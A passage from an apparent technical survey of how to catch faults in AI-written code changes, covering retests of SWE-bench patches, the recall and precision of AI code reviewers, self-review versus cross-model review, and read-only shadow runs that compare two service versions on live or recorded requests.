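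The study cannot show what share of faults the system catches, because it has no count of faults in the changes for which no test failed or among the weak catches that the filter discarded. Replaying old changes known to have caused incidents, as Datadog has done with an AI reviewer, would give an estimate of recall. Meta tested only changes that its model had flagged as risky, so precision might be lower on ordinary changes, where faults are probably rarer.

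Becker and colleagues also do not separate changes written by humans from those written by AI. This matters for the method as well as the statistics, because asking an engineer whether a value should have changed works only if the engineer knows. An engineer who wrote the code will usually know at once, but one who let an agent write it may have to find out first, and may be tempted to assume that the agent's change was right. The researchers are more optimistic and think that a surprising result helps engineers understand AI-written code.

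In a short account from February 2026, Meta presents the method as a way for testing to keep up with coding agents and writes that the tests need human review only when they have caught a bug. In the study, however, 33 of the 41 messages to engineers did not lead to a confirmed bug. The account gives no new figures, and Meta does not appear to have published newer results for catching tests elsewhere. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) deals instead with changes that carry so little risk that the company automates part of their review.

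### Retesting AI patches that had already passed

SWE-bench provides more direct evidence on AI-written changes. It is a benchmark of 2,294 problems that users and developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code, then writes a patch (a code change). The problem counts as solved if the patch passes the tests from the developers' fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI had software developers check for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

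Several researchers have written harder tests for these tasks and run them on patches that had already passed. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited for their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran the projects' other existing tests on 877 passing patches from three leading agents of the time, and 68 of the patches failed.

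They then used a tool called PatchDiff, which gives a language model both the developers' fix and the agent's patch and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. This is differential testing with the developers' fix in place of the parent version. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude random failures. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches.

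A difference in behaviour does not prove that a patch is wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not tell for the other 51. In one of the unclear cases, the charting library Matplotlib crashed when a program tried to save certain figures. Both the agent's patch and the developers' fix stopped the crash, but after reloading a figure, only the developers' version could still access the surface it was drawn on. The bug report did not specify which behaviour was right.

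Without someone to ask whether those 51 patches are acceptable, the share of differences that are faults could be anywhere from 29%, if all of them are acceptable, to 95%, if none are. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which is cautious because they count only the certain cases. The estimate assumes that their sample is typical of the patches that behave differently.

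*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find gaps in a project's tests and write new tests. Whenever an agent's patch and the developers' fix gave different results on the new tests, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault. For instance, a function in the plotting library seaborn was supposed to handle missing data. The original test only included points that were missing from both columns, so a patch that crashed when a value was missing from just one column still passed.

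The new tests showed that 26 of the 500 Verified tasks had insufficient tests. UTBoost also found that SWE-bench's test log parser could not handle test names spread over several lines, so it missed some results. Fixing the parser revealed 79 wrong patches in the Verified set that had been counted as solved.

The same lead researcher later built a more aggressive system with a different team, described in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The system first generates tests for the code around the developers' fix. A language model then writes mutants of the fix that are wrong but still pass the original tests, and the system generates further tests to reject them. It also uses correct variants of the fix to find tests that are too strict. The researchers ran the resulting tests on patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025.

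| Check on SWE-bench Verified | Model that wrote the tests | Passing patches checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existing tests, Wang and colleagues | none | 877 | 68 failed (7.8%) |
| PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 877 | 260 behaved differently (29.6%), about 11% of all patches estimated wrong |
| UTBoost, Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 584, on the 26 weakly tested tasks | 92 overturned (15.7%) |
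| SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues | GPT-5 (2025) | 11,041 | 2,184 overturned (19.8%) |

The percentages depend heavily on the tests and on the choice of tasks. UTBoost's 15.7% covers only tasks where it had already found a weakness. When the SWE-ABS team ran UTBoost's tests on all 11,041 patches, the tests rejected 105, or about 1%. SWE-ABS's own stronger tests rejected about twenty times as many. They also lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

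Stronger tests can be too strict. Despite automatic checks for this, the SWE-ABS researchers found by hand that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required some detail specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding the 53 tasks would still leave 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

Some of the remaining cases are debatable too. In the paper's main example, the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and failed a new test with a numeric password. Numeric passwords do not appear in the paper's summary of the request, so the requirement to handle them comes from the fix.

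The benchmark's original tests have the same problem. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in the Verified set that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). Because SWE-bench's tests accept wrong patches on some tasks and reject correct ones on others, its scores are a poor guide to how many AI-written changes are faulty.

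The safer conclusion is that a noticeable share of AI-written patches pass their tests but are still wrong, as Deng and colleagues also found with InfraDev. But the new tests, like AdverTest's, depended on a correct version of the code, so the figures don't show how many wrong patches an adversarial reviewer would stop before a merge.

In some cases, a patch can be compared with the parent version instead of the fix. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged to be wrong, 11 solved the reported problem but broke something else. In the mathematics library SymPy, for example, creating an ordinary point could fail with an error about imaginary coordinates when a certain option was off. One agent's patch skipped the check whenever the option was off, so the library then accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The parent version rejects such points, so comparing the patch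 with it could reveal the mistake.

Six of the 22 patches were partial fixes that repaired the problem for some inputs but not others. Comparing these patches with the parent version doesn't help, because both versions are wrong on the inputs the agent overlooked. Such omissions seem common. SWE-ABS classified 100 rejected patches and attributed 35 to incomplete fixes and 47 to faulty logic.

Agents also tend to do more than the task requires. In the sample of 77, the difference in behaviour came from something extra in the agent's patch in 21 cases and from something missing in only 4. Extra behaviour explained 8 of the 22 wrong patches. The parts of a change that nobody asked for are therefore a reasonable place for an adversarial reviewer to start.

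### Can models find counterexamples on their own?

Without a correct version to compare with, a reviewer has to work out from the specification where the code will fail. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark that tests this skill. It contains 324 incorrect solutions to algorithmic problems, each with a full description of the problem and the permitted inputs. The model has to supply a counterexample, which is a permitted input for which the program gives the wrong answer.

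The models tested included OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which could solve up to half of the problems themselves, judging by their ratings. The study found that refuting a subtly wrong program can sometimes be harder for a model than writing a correct one. This is plausible, because a model can write its own solution using a familiar method, but to refute someone else's it has to follow unfamiliar reasoning and find the error. Both models date from early 2025 and are now far behind the best, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

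Part of the difficulty may be choosing which code to test. Wang and colleagues compared PatchDiff with CoverUp, a tool that uses the same language model to write tests for as much of the code as possible. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 56 of 133 patches. CoverUp wrote tests for only 40, partly because it had trouble setting up the projects, and none of those tests exposed a difference. PatchDiff had the advantage of using both versions of the code and information about which functions the patches affected.

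REFUTE is also easier than real review in two respects. Its problem descriptions are precise enough to settle whether an answer is right, and every program in it is known to be wrong, so a model never has to search sound code for faults. At Meta, most changes were sound, even among those flagged as risky, and the specification was often only a title, a summary and whatever the author remembered.

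## How often do AI reviewers that read a change find its faults?

Many AI code reviewers read a change, sometimes run parts of the code, and leave written comments rather than a failing test. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), Datadog reconstructed changes that had contributed to past incidents and ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on each one as if the original review were still open. It then asked the engineers responsible for those incidents whether the comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than 10 cases, or about 22%, which was more than for any other tool Datadog evaluated.

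The sample was small. If "more than 10" means 11, Datadog replayed about 50 incidents, and the true share could be from about 13% to 35%. The sample was also hard, because every change had already passed human review, so finding even a fifth of the faults that people missed would be useful.

But the engineers knew what had gone wrong. A comment such as "check how this affects the service that reads the queue" looks very useful to someone who remembers that the queue failed, but the change's original author might have dismissed it. A stricter replay would mix these comments with comments on changes that did no harm, and show them all to engineers who don't know the outcomes.

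Testing the reviewer on harmless changes would also give a false-alarm rate, which OpenAI does not report. Since few changes cause incidents, useful warnings could easily get lost among comments on other changes. Some of those comments might point to real but smaller faults, or they might be noise.

OpenAI, which sells Codex, published the result as a customer story and didn't name the other tools or say who wrote the changes. So the 22% is an encouraging estimate of recall on one company's worst misses, but it can't be applied to AI-written changes in general.

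### What the laboratories report about their own reviewers

OpenAI explains the design of its reviewer in a more technical post. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that they deliberately gave up some recall for precision. They want the reviewer to make comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

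As an invented example, suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and that a false alarm does further harm, in lost time and trust, equal to another 20 minutes. If the fault would take an hour to deal with later, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. For a fault that would take only 15 minutes, the chance has to be at least about 86%. For one that would take 100 hours, even 1% is enough.

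The formula alone therefore doesn't favour a reviewer that comments rarely, since it can justify warnings about disastrous faults even when they are unlikely to be right. The argument for precision is that comments can't prevent faults if developers don't read them, and Trębacz and colleagues expect developers to bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. The researchers accept a much more sensitive checker during the training of code-writing models, where no person has to read the alarms.

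The threshold for the one-hour fault also falls, from 37.5% to about 26%, if the reviewer attaches a failing case that the author can confirm in one minute. This is another reason to prefer a failing case to an objection alone.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer with access to the whole repository and permission to run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the diff. In use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors edit the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. These edit rates are only a rough proxy for precision, because an author may make a harmless edit to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct comment.

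The post also compares recall on AI-written and human-written code, which is rare. The team took issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, then measured how many of them GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of computation. Its recall was consistently higher on human-written code, and it fell faster on code written by Codex when the model had less computation.

The author and reviewer are the same underlying model here, so they may miss the same kinds of faults. But the faults in Codex's code may have been harder to find. The test leaves out any fault that the earlier reviewer missed, so it probably overstates recall for both kinds of code.

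Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a product in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to verify what they find and rank the results by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Anthropic runs it on nearly all its own changes, and the share with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agents report something on 84% of changes with more than 1,000 changed lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50.

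Anthropic adds that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Precision could still be below 99%, because an engineer who doubts a comment can ignore it without marking it. Anthropic gives no recall figure. Its best example is a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication. The change's author said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem.

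### Tests on known faults

Measuring recall requires a collection of changes with known faults. Several research groups have built such collections, which differ mainly in where the faults come from.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested four tools, PR-Agent, Devin Review, Claude Code and Codex, on issues that human reviewers had raised. The tools found only about 40% of these issues. Human comments are a debatable standard, because a tool gets no credit for finding a real fault that the human reviewer missed.

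In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trace the faulty lines behind SWE-bench's bug reports to the changes that introduced them, then have an AI reviewer examine those changes. Their verified set contains 174 faults in Python projects, all of which got past the original review.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of fault. Half of its 1,000 public tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out and the author then fixed. The other half contain a bug that people discovered only after the merge. The reviewing agent gets the repository as it was at the time and isn't told that there is a bug. Three language models decide whether any of the agent's findings match the known bug, and they agreed closely with people on a sample of 40.

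Security is the subject of *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), which covers 265 changes with known vulnerabilities.

| Study | Source of the faults | Reviewers tested | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Human review comments | 4 tools | about 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Bugs reported after the merge | 8 research set-ups | up to about 33% |
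| Pereira and colleagues | Same | Gemini Code Assist (Google) | 8.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that reviewers caught before the merge | 10 models, top 5 findings | 43.0% to 79.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs found after the merge | Same | 23.0% to 64.2% |
| *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* | Known vulnerabilities | 8 agents | 32.5% to 78.1% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the age and size of the models. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, is the only one that both Pereira's and Yang's teams tested. It found 33.7% of the faults in Pereira's set when it could critique and revise its own review, and 33.4% of the post-merge bugs in Yang's. Claude Opus 5, a much newer and larger model, had the best result in the table. In Yang's tests, average recall across both kinds of bug rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, about five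 months later.

Tests on public code may overstate how well these models find bugs, because the bugs and their fixes have been online for up to a decade and a model could have seen them in training. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, therefore built another 800 tasks from two large internal repositories. Recall was up to 25.5% lower on these tasks, although newer models still did better than older ones. The drop does not necessarily mean that the models had memorised the public bugs. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the internal code were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46.1% in the public code, and this difference explains about a fifth of the drop.

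Datadog's 22% seems less odd given that the company's code is private, its replay used a Codex version from January 2026 or earlier, and a fault that causes an incident often involves several services.

Studies of AI reviewers report precision much less often than recall. Yang and colleagues measure only recall. Claude Opus 5 made about six findings per change. At most one or two of them could match the known bug, and nobody checked the rest. A team would have to read about 600 findings for 100 changes like these.

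Pereira and colleagues come closest to measuring precision with a "usefulness rate", the share of comments that either identify the known fault or make some other constructive suggestion. Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the known faults. A team that judged it by how many comments developers liked would greatly underestimate how many faults it misses. The laboratories' figures for comments acted on or not marked as wrong could mislead in the same way.

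The judges' labels are also uncertain. When three expert developers labelled 60 of the review comments in Pereira's study, pairs of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. The language model that served as the main judge matched the majority on 71.7%. Small differences between tools in such a study are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Why reviewers miss faults

When AI reviewers miss a fault, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Yang and colleagues logged six leading models and found that they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. The models had therefore opened the faulty file in roughly nine out of ten misses.

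One reason is that reading the code often isn't enough to tell whether it has a fault. The agents spent about three quarters of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running anything. Claude Opus 5 ran code a little more often than the other agents, which helped it find some bugs they missed. In a video downloader, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them and found that it worked for only two of nine livestream pages. In another project, it installed the build tools to prove that the finished program would lack a file it needed. Reading the diff would not have shown either fault with certainty.

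The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required outside knowledge, after adjusting for the size of the change and other factors. Large changes and changes that mixed code with tests and settings were harder to review. Changes that fixed an earlier bug were also harder, possibly because the AI reviewer focused on whether the fix worked and checked less carefully for what else it broke.

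Agents also guess wrongly about intent. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described it as correct. In another project, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. This weakness is more worrying for AI-written changes, which usually come with a fluent description of what they do. Testora, the tool that compares two versions of a Python library, also relies on such descriptions, but it can check them against a difference in behaviour between the versions.

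AI reviewers also raise false alarms when they misread what a change is meant to do. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models tend to criticise correct code when they judge it against its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review*, a practitioner's account, gives examples. One reviewer agent flagged a database query that lacked the usual rule separating customers' data. A second agent found that all seven related files in the service deliberately applied the separation by hand. Another reviewer called a component unused because both places that used it were outside the diff.

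In that system, a second agent tries to refute every finding. According to the account, 30% to 60% of findings were invalid when a single agent did the review, compared with about 7% with the second agent in place, over more than 500 changes. But the 7% is the share of findings that the second agent rejects, so an agent that accepted everything would reduce it to zero. People check only about a tenth of the rejections, and the account describes no similar check on accepted findings. It also gives no recall figure.

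A reviewer's instructions can also affect how many bugs it reports. The standard review prompt of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool encourages models to report only important findings. When Yang and colleagues encouraged them to be comprehensive instead, the recall of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 65.6% to 71.3% on bugs from before the merge and from 49.0% to 54.0% on later ones, at about the same cost. So the model had been able to find some bugs that it did not report under the standard prompt. Claude Opus 5, which already reported more, gained almost nothing.

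### Thirteen per cent or a hundred

*The Bug That Shipped*, a newsletter article from Vagabond Research, makes a much stronger claim about instructions. In more than 3,000 trials, five models wrote code for ten tasks with common production failure patterns and then reviewed that code. They caught the critical failure 13% of the time, but explained it every time when asked about it more directly. The article is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed.

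In one task, the models wrote a function that retries a failed request after one second, then two, then four, and they judged the logic sound. But if a payment service goes down briefly, thousands of clients on the same schedule will retry in waves and may keep it from recovering. The usual fix is to add some randomness to each wait. In another task, the models wrote a scheduler and protected it against two threads colliding inside one program. They overlooked that a company usually runs several copies of the program, so each copy would send the same email or take the same payment.

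The worst case was a function that exports a database table to a file. It loaded the whole table into memory, but the review praised it for processing the table row by row. When asked about a table with 500 million rows, the models calculated that the function would need about 500 GB of memory and recommended the right fix.

However, the comparison is uneven. The article describes the second condition as asking what could break in production, but its examples are far more specific. The open question was something like "Any concerns?", while the other was "What happens if 1,000 clients hit this simultaneously?" The second question already contains the failing case, so the model only has to work out the consequence. Someone who knows to ask it has already found most of the fault. The author concedes that a gap was to be expected and is surprised only by its size.

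The article doesn't report how often the models describe a failure when asked the same leading questions about sound code, such as functions that do handle 1,000 clients or 500 million rows. That control is needed to interpret the 100%, because a model that always described the failure suggested in the question would score 100% too. The detailed and correct explanations in the examples make it unlikely that this accounts for the whole result.

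Even the 13% depends on what counts as a fault. A retry function without randomness is fine in a script that one person runs, and in the article's examples nobody told the models that thousands of clients would use it. Open reviews caught the synchronised retries 4% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, and the duplicate scheduler 0% to 8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 caught thread-safety problems 99% of the time but was the worst model at catching the synchronised retries.

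The result still suggests that a team could ask the reviewer about two copies of a program, many clients at once or a huge table whenever a change touches a network or a database. Nobody needs to have spotted a particular bug to ask these questions. How many false alarms they would raise is unknown.

### Does a fresh context or a different model help?

In the newsletter experiment, each model wrote and reviewed its code in the same session. A copy on X, KatanaLarp (2026), *The Bug That Shipped*, has a methodology note that lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 and gives a higher number of trials, over 3,700. The author argues that a lack of context can't be the problem, since the session contained everything the model needed. But staying in the same session could also have anchored the model to its earlier reasoning, and the experiment didn't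 test reviews in a fresh session.

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examines models that translated old code into a modern form and then checked whether its behaviour had stayed the same. Self-review caught about 68% of the unintended changes in behaviour overall, but the rate varied widely between models. One model approved all of its own mistakes, while the model that made the most mistakes caught all of them.

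The first model's explanations were strange. For example, it argued that the new code must behave the same because it used the same division operator. That operator caused the fault, because 7 / 2 gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3.

There is only weak evidence that models prefer code because they wrote it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude chose between its own solution to a small programming task and one by another model, DeepSeek. It picked its own solution 11.8 percentage points more often than a neutral model picked that solution. Much of this gap came from a preference for documented code, which Claude tends to write, and the gap disappeared when the code had a uniform style. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

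Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. A program first confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model that had written the draft rejected such edits about as often as a fresh model did. The drafts were text rather than code, so the result only partly applies to code review.

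If models don't favour their own code as such, reviewing it in a fresh session with the same model may make little difference, and there is some evidence of this. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. A new Claude session caught 27.1% of the errors, and the original session caught 28.3%. The new session raised somewhat fewer false alarms, but the overall difference was not significant.

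A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found more errors than two Claude reviews, but much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.7%, while two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. All the material was in Korean, only a third of it was code, and an unaudited program determined which errors each review had found.

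*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution to each problem. A reviewer received only the problem and the solution, could not run anything, and returned a final version. Hidden tests determined whether that version was correct.

| Author of the draft | No review | Same model reviews | Other model reviews |
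|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 could evidently repair many of its own mistakes on a second reading, so a model reviewing its own code does not repeat every error. Claude did somewhat better on the same drafts. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13 that had been correct. The stronger model was the better reviewer in both comparisons. A reviewer that had to produce a failing case before changing the code would probably have left most of those 13 alone.

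Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

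The security benchmark supports the same conclusion. Its eight agents all missed the same 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities. Eight agents that erred independently would have missed only about 11, even if each had the weakest agent's recall of 32.5%. Some vulnerabilities are presumably hard for any reader, in which case a ninth model would probably miss them too.

Yang and colleagues tested mixed teams of models. GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 65.6% of the pre-merge bugs and 49.0% of the later ones. Combining three independent reviews by Sol raised these figures to 68.0% and 53.6%. Combining reviews by three different models gave 66.8% and 52.8%, so mixing models brought no extra benefit. Both arrangements cost more than three times as much as a single review, while the more comprehensive prompt achieved more with little change in cost.

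But some appealing anecdotes describe a second model finding what the first missed. In *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent*, Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada (2026) had Claude Code write a website that lists scientific software and scores how ready each package is for use. Claude Code then called Codex in a fresh context to look for ways the site could fail, with a concrete scenario for each. The team filed 25 issues in all, and another review after the repairs found more problems.

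One fault was that the code treated a failed download of a package's introductory file as proof that the package had none, and lowered the package's score without an error message. Yoshimi and colleagues do not claim that the reviewer was formally independent. Nobody gave Claude Code the same hostile instructions in a fresh session, so the improvement might have come from the second model, the clean context or the request to look for failures.

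## How does a read-only shadow run compare two versions?

A shadow run checks a change against situations that come from users, whereas an AI reviewer, whether it writes tests or comments, uses only situations it comes up with itself. In the online shop, the candidate version rejected postcodes with a trailing space, which an old release of the phone app adds. Suppose a customer with that app asks what delivery will cost. Answering doesn't change the shop's records, so both versions can safely answer the same question.

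A proxy, a program that passes customers' requests to the shop's servers, forwards the request to the current version. The current version replies that delivery is free, and the customer sees this reply. The proxy also sends a copy of the request, with the same identifier, to the candidate version. The candidate version replies that the postcode is invalid, but this reply goes only into a log.

Another program uses the identifier to match the two replies. It *normalises* them by removing differences that don't matter, such as the time each server put on its reply, and then compares the remaining fields. One reply contains a delivery fee of zero and the other contains an error. If 400 customers run into the same problem, the program groups their requests so the developers have one item to look into. They would probably notice the spaces after opening a few of the requests.

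Some tools copy requests to a second version but don't compare the replies. Istio's *Mirroring* describes a set-up in which the software that directs traffic between a company's services sends copies of requests to the candidate version and discards its replies. The copies travel separately from the user's own request, so a slow candidate version doesn't keep the user waiting. A team could see from the candidate version's logs that it crashes or responds slowly, but to notice a wrong delivery fee, the team would have to keep the replies and compare them with the current version's.

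### Live copies and recorded requests

The shop's proxy copies requests live, so both versions receive them at almost the same moment. The alternative is to record requests and replay them later. In Google's podcast episode *Client-Transparent Migrations*, the engineer Pavan Adharapurapu explains how his team used replay when moving hundreds of Google's web interfaces to a new platform. The team continuously recorded a sample of requests, along with the old system's responses and its changes to stored data. The team later ran the same requests through the new system and worked on the differences until they disappeared.

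With a recording, developers can test a repair on the exact requests that exposed the fault. They can also replay traffic at different rates to find out how a new service copes with heavy load, as Netflix's *Migrate mission-critical traffic at scale without downtime* describes. However, the data may have changed since the recording. If the shop records a request on Monday and raises its delivery prices overnight, Tuesday's reply will differ from the recorded one even if the new code is sound. Running the old request through both versions on Tuesday avoids this problem but takes more computing.

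Requests that depend on each other have to stay together and in order. A request to view a basket tests very little without the earlier requests that filled it. Slides from the ATS Summit (2019), a meeting about the Apache Traffic Server proxy, describe a tool that records a percentage of sessions in full. OpenSearch's *Replay captured traffic* covers moving a search engine's data to a new installation. It warns operators to finish restoring the saved copy before starting the replay, because otherwise old and new changes can end up in the wrong order.

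Netflix has also tried copying requests in different places. Having customers' devices send each request twice uses up the devices' resources, ties the test to slow app releases and can expose untested server code to attackers. If a server makes the copies, the copying code runs alongside the code that serves customers, so a mistake in it could affect them. A dedicated service that replays recorded requests avoids these problems, but the company has to maintain another system.

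### How operators keep the run read-only

Delivery quotes are an easy case. Placing an order has side effects, which the operator has to block.

The simplest safeguard is to leave out requests that look like writes, based on their HTTP method. Web requests usually use GET to read data and POST, PUT or DELETE to change it. Diffy, Twitter's comparison tool, ignores POST, PUT and DELETE requests unless the user sets an option to include them. According to its documentation, side effects can be dangerous on production systems. This filter can still let writes through, because a GET request can increase a counter or send an email if a developer wrote it that way. It also excludes some harmless reads, because many services use POST for long searches that change nothing.

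Restricted credentials give stronger protection. If the candidate version logs in to the database with a read-only account, the database rejects every write the code attempts. But the rejection can cause an error that wouldn't occur after release. For example, if the code saves a view count before it calculates the delivery fee, the failed write may stop the code before the calculation, leaving the calculation untested.

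To get past that point, the operator can replace services that have side effects with *stubs*, which accept a call and return a plausible answer. A stub for the payment service could report a successful payment without charging anyone and record the amount for the comparison. But if the stub always reports success, the run won't show how the candidate version handles a declined card.

Google's team had a similar way to compare changes to stored data without making them twice. A migration usually leaves some layers of a system unchanged, often including the database. The team captured the messages each version sent to these layers to see what it was trying to write. Comparing replies alone can miss differences in these writes. In Adharapurapu's example, two systems reject an update with invalid credentials and return the same error, but one modifies the record before checking the credentials.

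The operator can also let the candidate version write to its own database. According to Netflix, the two databases must be separate and identical when the replay begins, and the replay must include every type of request that changes the data. Otherwise, their contents will diverge. If the shop replays orders but not cancellations, the cloned database will soon show less stock than the real one, and the two versions will return different results for what is available.

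If a write reaches the real database, a customer might pay twice or receive two confirmation emails. Some mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose the candidate version stores a wrong delivery fee in a table that the current version also reads. The current version then shows customers the wrong fee, and developers miss the fault because both versions use the same number and their replies match.

Even requests that only read data can have effects that customers notice. Google's list of things a user can observe includes bills, usage limits and activity charts as well as stored data. If a company charges customers per request or limits how many they can send, it has to make sure the copied requests don't count. A read-only database account doesn't guarantee this, because other services often count the requests.

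### Personal data and extra load

Live requests contain names, addresses and sometimes messages or medical details. A shadow run copies these into test servers and logs, which more employees may be able to read. *Migrating Netflix to GraphQL Safely*, by Shin, Shikhare and Emmanuel, describes how Netflix engineers excluded personally identifiable information and used replay only for less sensitive features. The engineers would have liked a mechanism that enforced this exclusion.

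The recording tool from the ATS Summit removes sensitive data after capture, which can also remove the detail that triggers a fault. If the shop replaced every customer's postcode with a made-up one, the trailing space would disappear, and the candidate version would pass. A safer approach for this kind of fault is to compare the full replies in memory and store only what developers need to investigate a difference.

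Copying every request roughly doubles the work. The candidate version needs its own servers, and if it reads from the real database, the database must answer twice as many queries. An overloaded database also slows down the current version, so a run that never writes anything can still harm customers. Operators can limit the extra load by copying only a percentage of requests, which they can set in Istio.

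### Noise and Diffy's three copies

Two copies of the same program often give different replies to the same request. The replies may contain the current time or a random number, or list items in no fixed order. The data may also change between replies. In Netflix's example, a service lists the audio and video streams available for a film. If someone adds a language just after the first version replies, the second version returns a longer list.

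Normalisation deals with the predictable part of this noise. Netflix removes timestamps and sorts lists before comparing them. For changing data, it records which versions of the underlying data each reply used and discards comparisons where these differ. But every rule of this kind can hide a fault. Sorting a list is harmless if the order doesn't matter, but in search results it would hide a broken ranking. Adharapurapu points out that even extra white space, which the common data format JSON permits, may break a badly written customer program.

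Developers don't always know which differences to count as noise. Shin and colleagues found differences in text encoding, the precision of dates and the rounding of decimals. They also had to decide whether an empty list and a missing list meant the same thing. Because they couldn't easily check how the apps would react, they kept the existing behaviour where they could.

Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes a way to measure noise instead of predicting it. Diffy sends each request to three copies of a service. The *candidate* runs the new code, and the *primary* and *secondary* both run the last version known to be good. Any difference between the primary's and secondary's responses must be noise, since their code is identical. The maintained version of the tool, OpenDiffy, works the same way.

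It isn't enough to ignore a difference whenever the primary and secondary also disagree on that request. Twitter's example is a reply that contains a random true or false value. The primary and secondary agree half the time by chance, and in half of those cases the candidate has the other value. The tool would therefore raise a false alarm on a quarter of all requests. Diffy instead counts how often each pair disagrees over many requests and ignores a difference if the two rates are about the same. With invented numbers for 10,000 requests to the shop:

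| Field in the reply | Primary and secondary disagree | Primary and candidate disagree | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of reply | 10,000 | 10,000 | Noise |
| Recommended products | 3,000 | 3,020 | Noise |
| Delivery fee | 0 | 40 | Changed behaviour |

The delivery fee stands out even though it differs on far fewer requests than the other fields. The method is much weaker for noisy fields. Chance alone would typically move each count for recommended products up or down by about 46, so a fault that affected another 10 requests would go unnoticed.

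Some faults don't change the rate of disagreement. Suppose the random value should be true half the time, but the candidate always returns true. It still disagrees with the primary on half the requests, as often as the secondary does, so Diffy wouldn't report the fault. A team that cares about such a field has to check separately how often each value occurs.

Diffy runs each copied request three times, in addition to the run that serves the user. It doesn't need handwritten tests and works with any live or recorded requests the team supplies. Twitter assumes that two versions can be considered equivalent if they give similar replies to a large and diverse enough set of requests. This equivalence covers only replies, and the method alone can't show whether the requests were diverse enough.

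### GitHub's comparison inside one program

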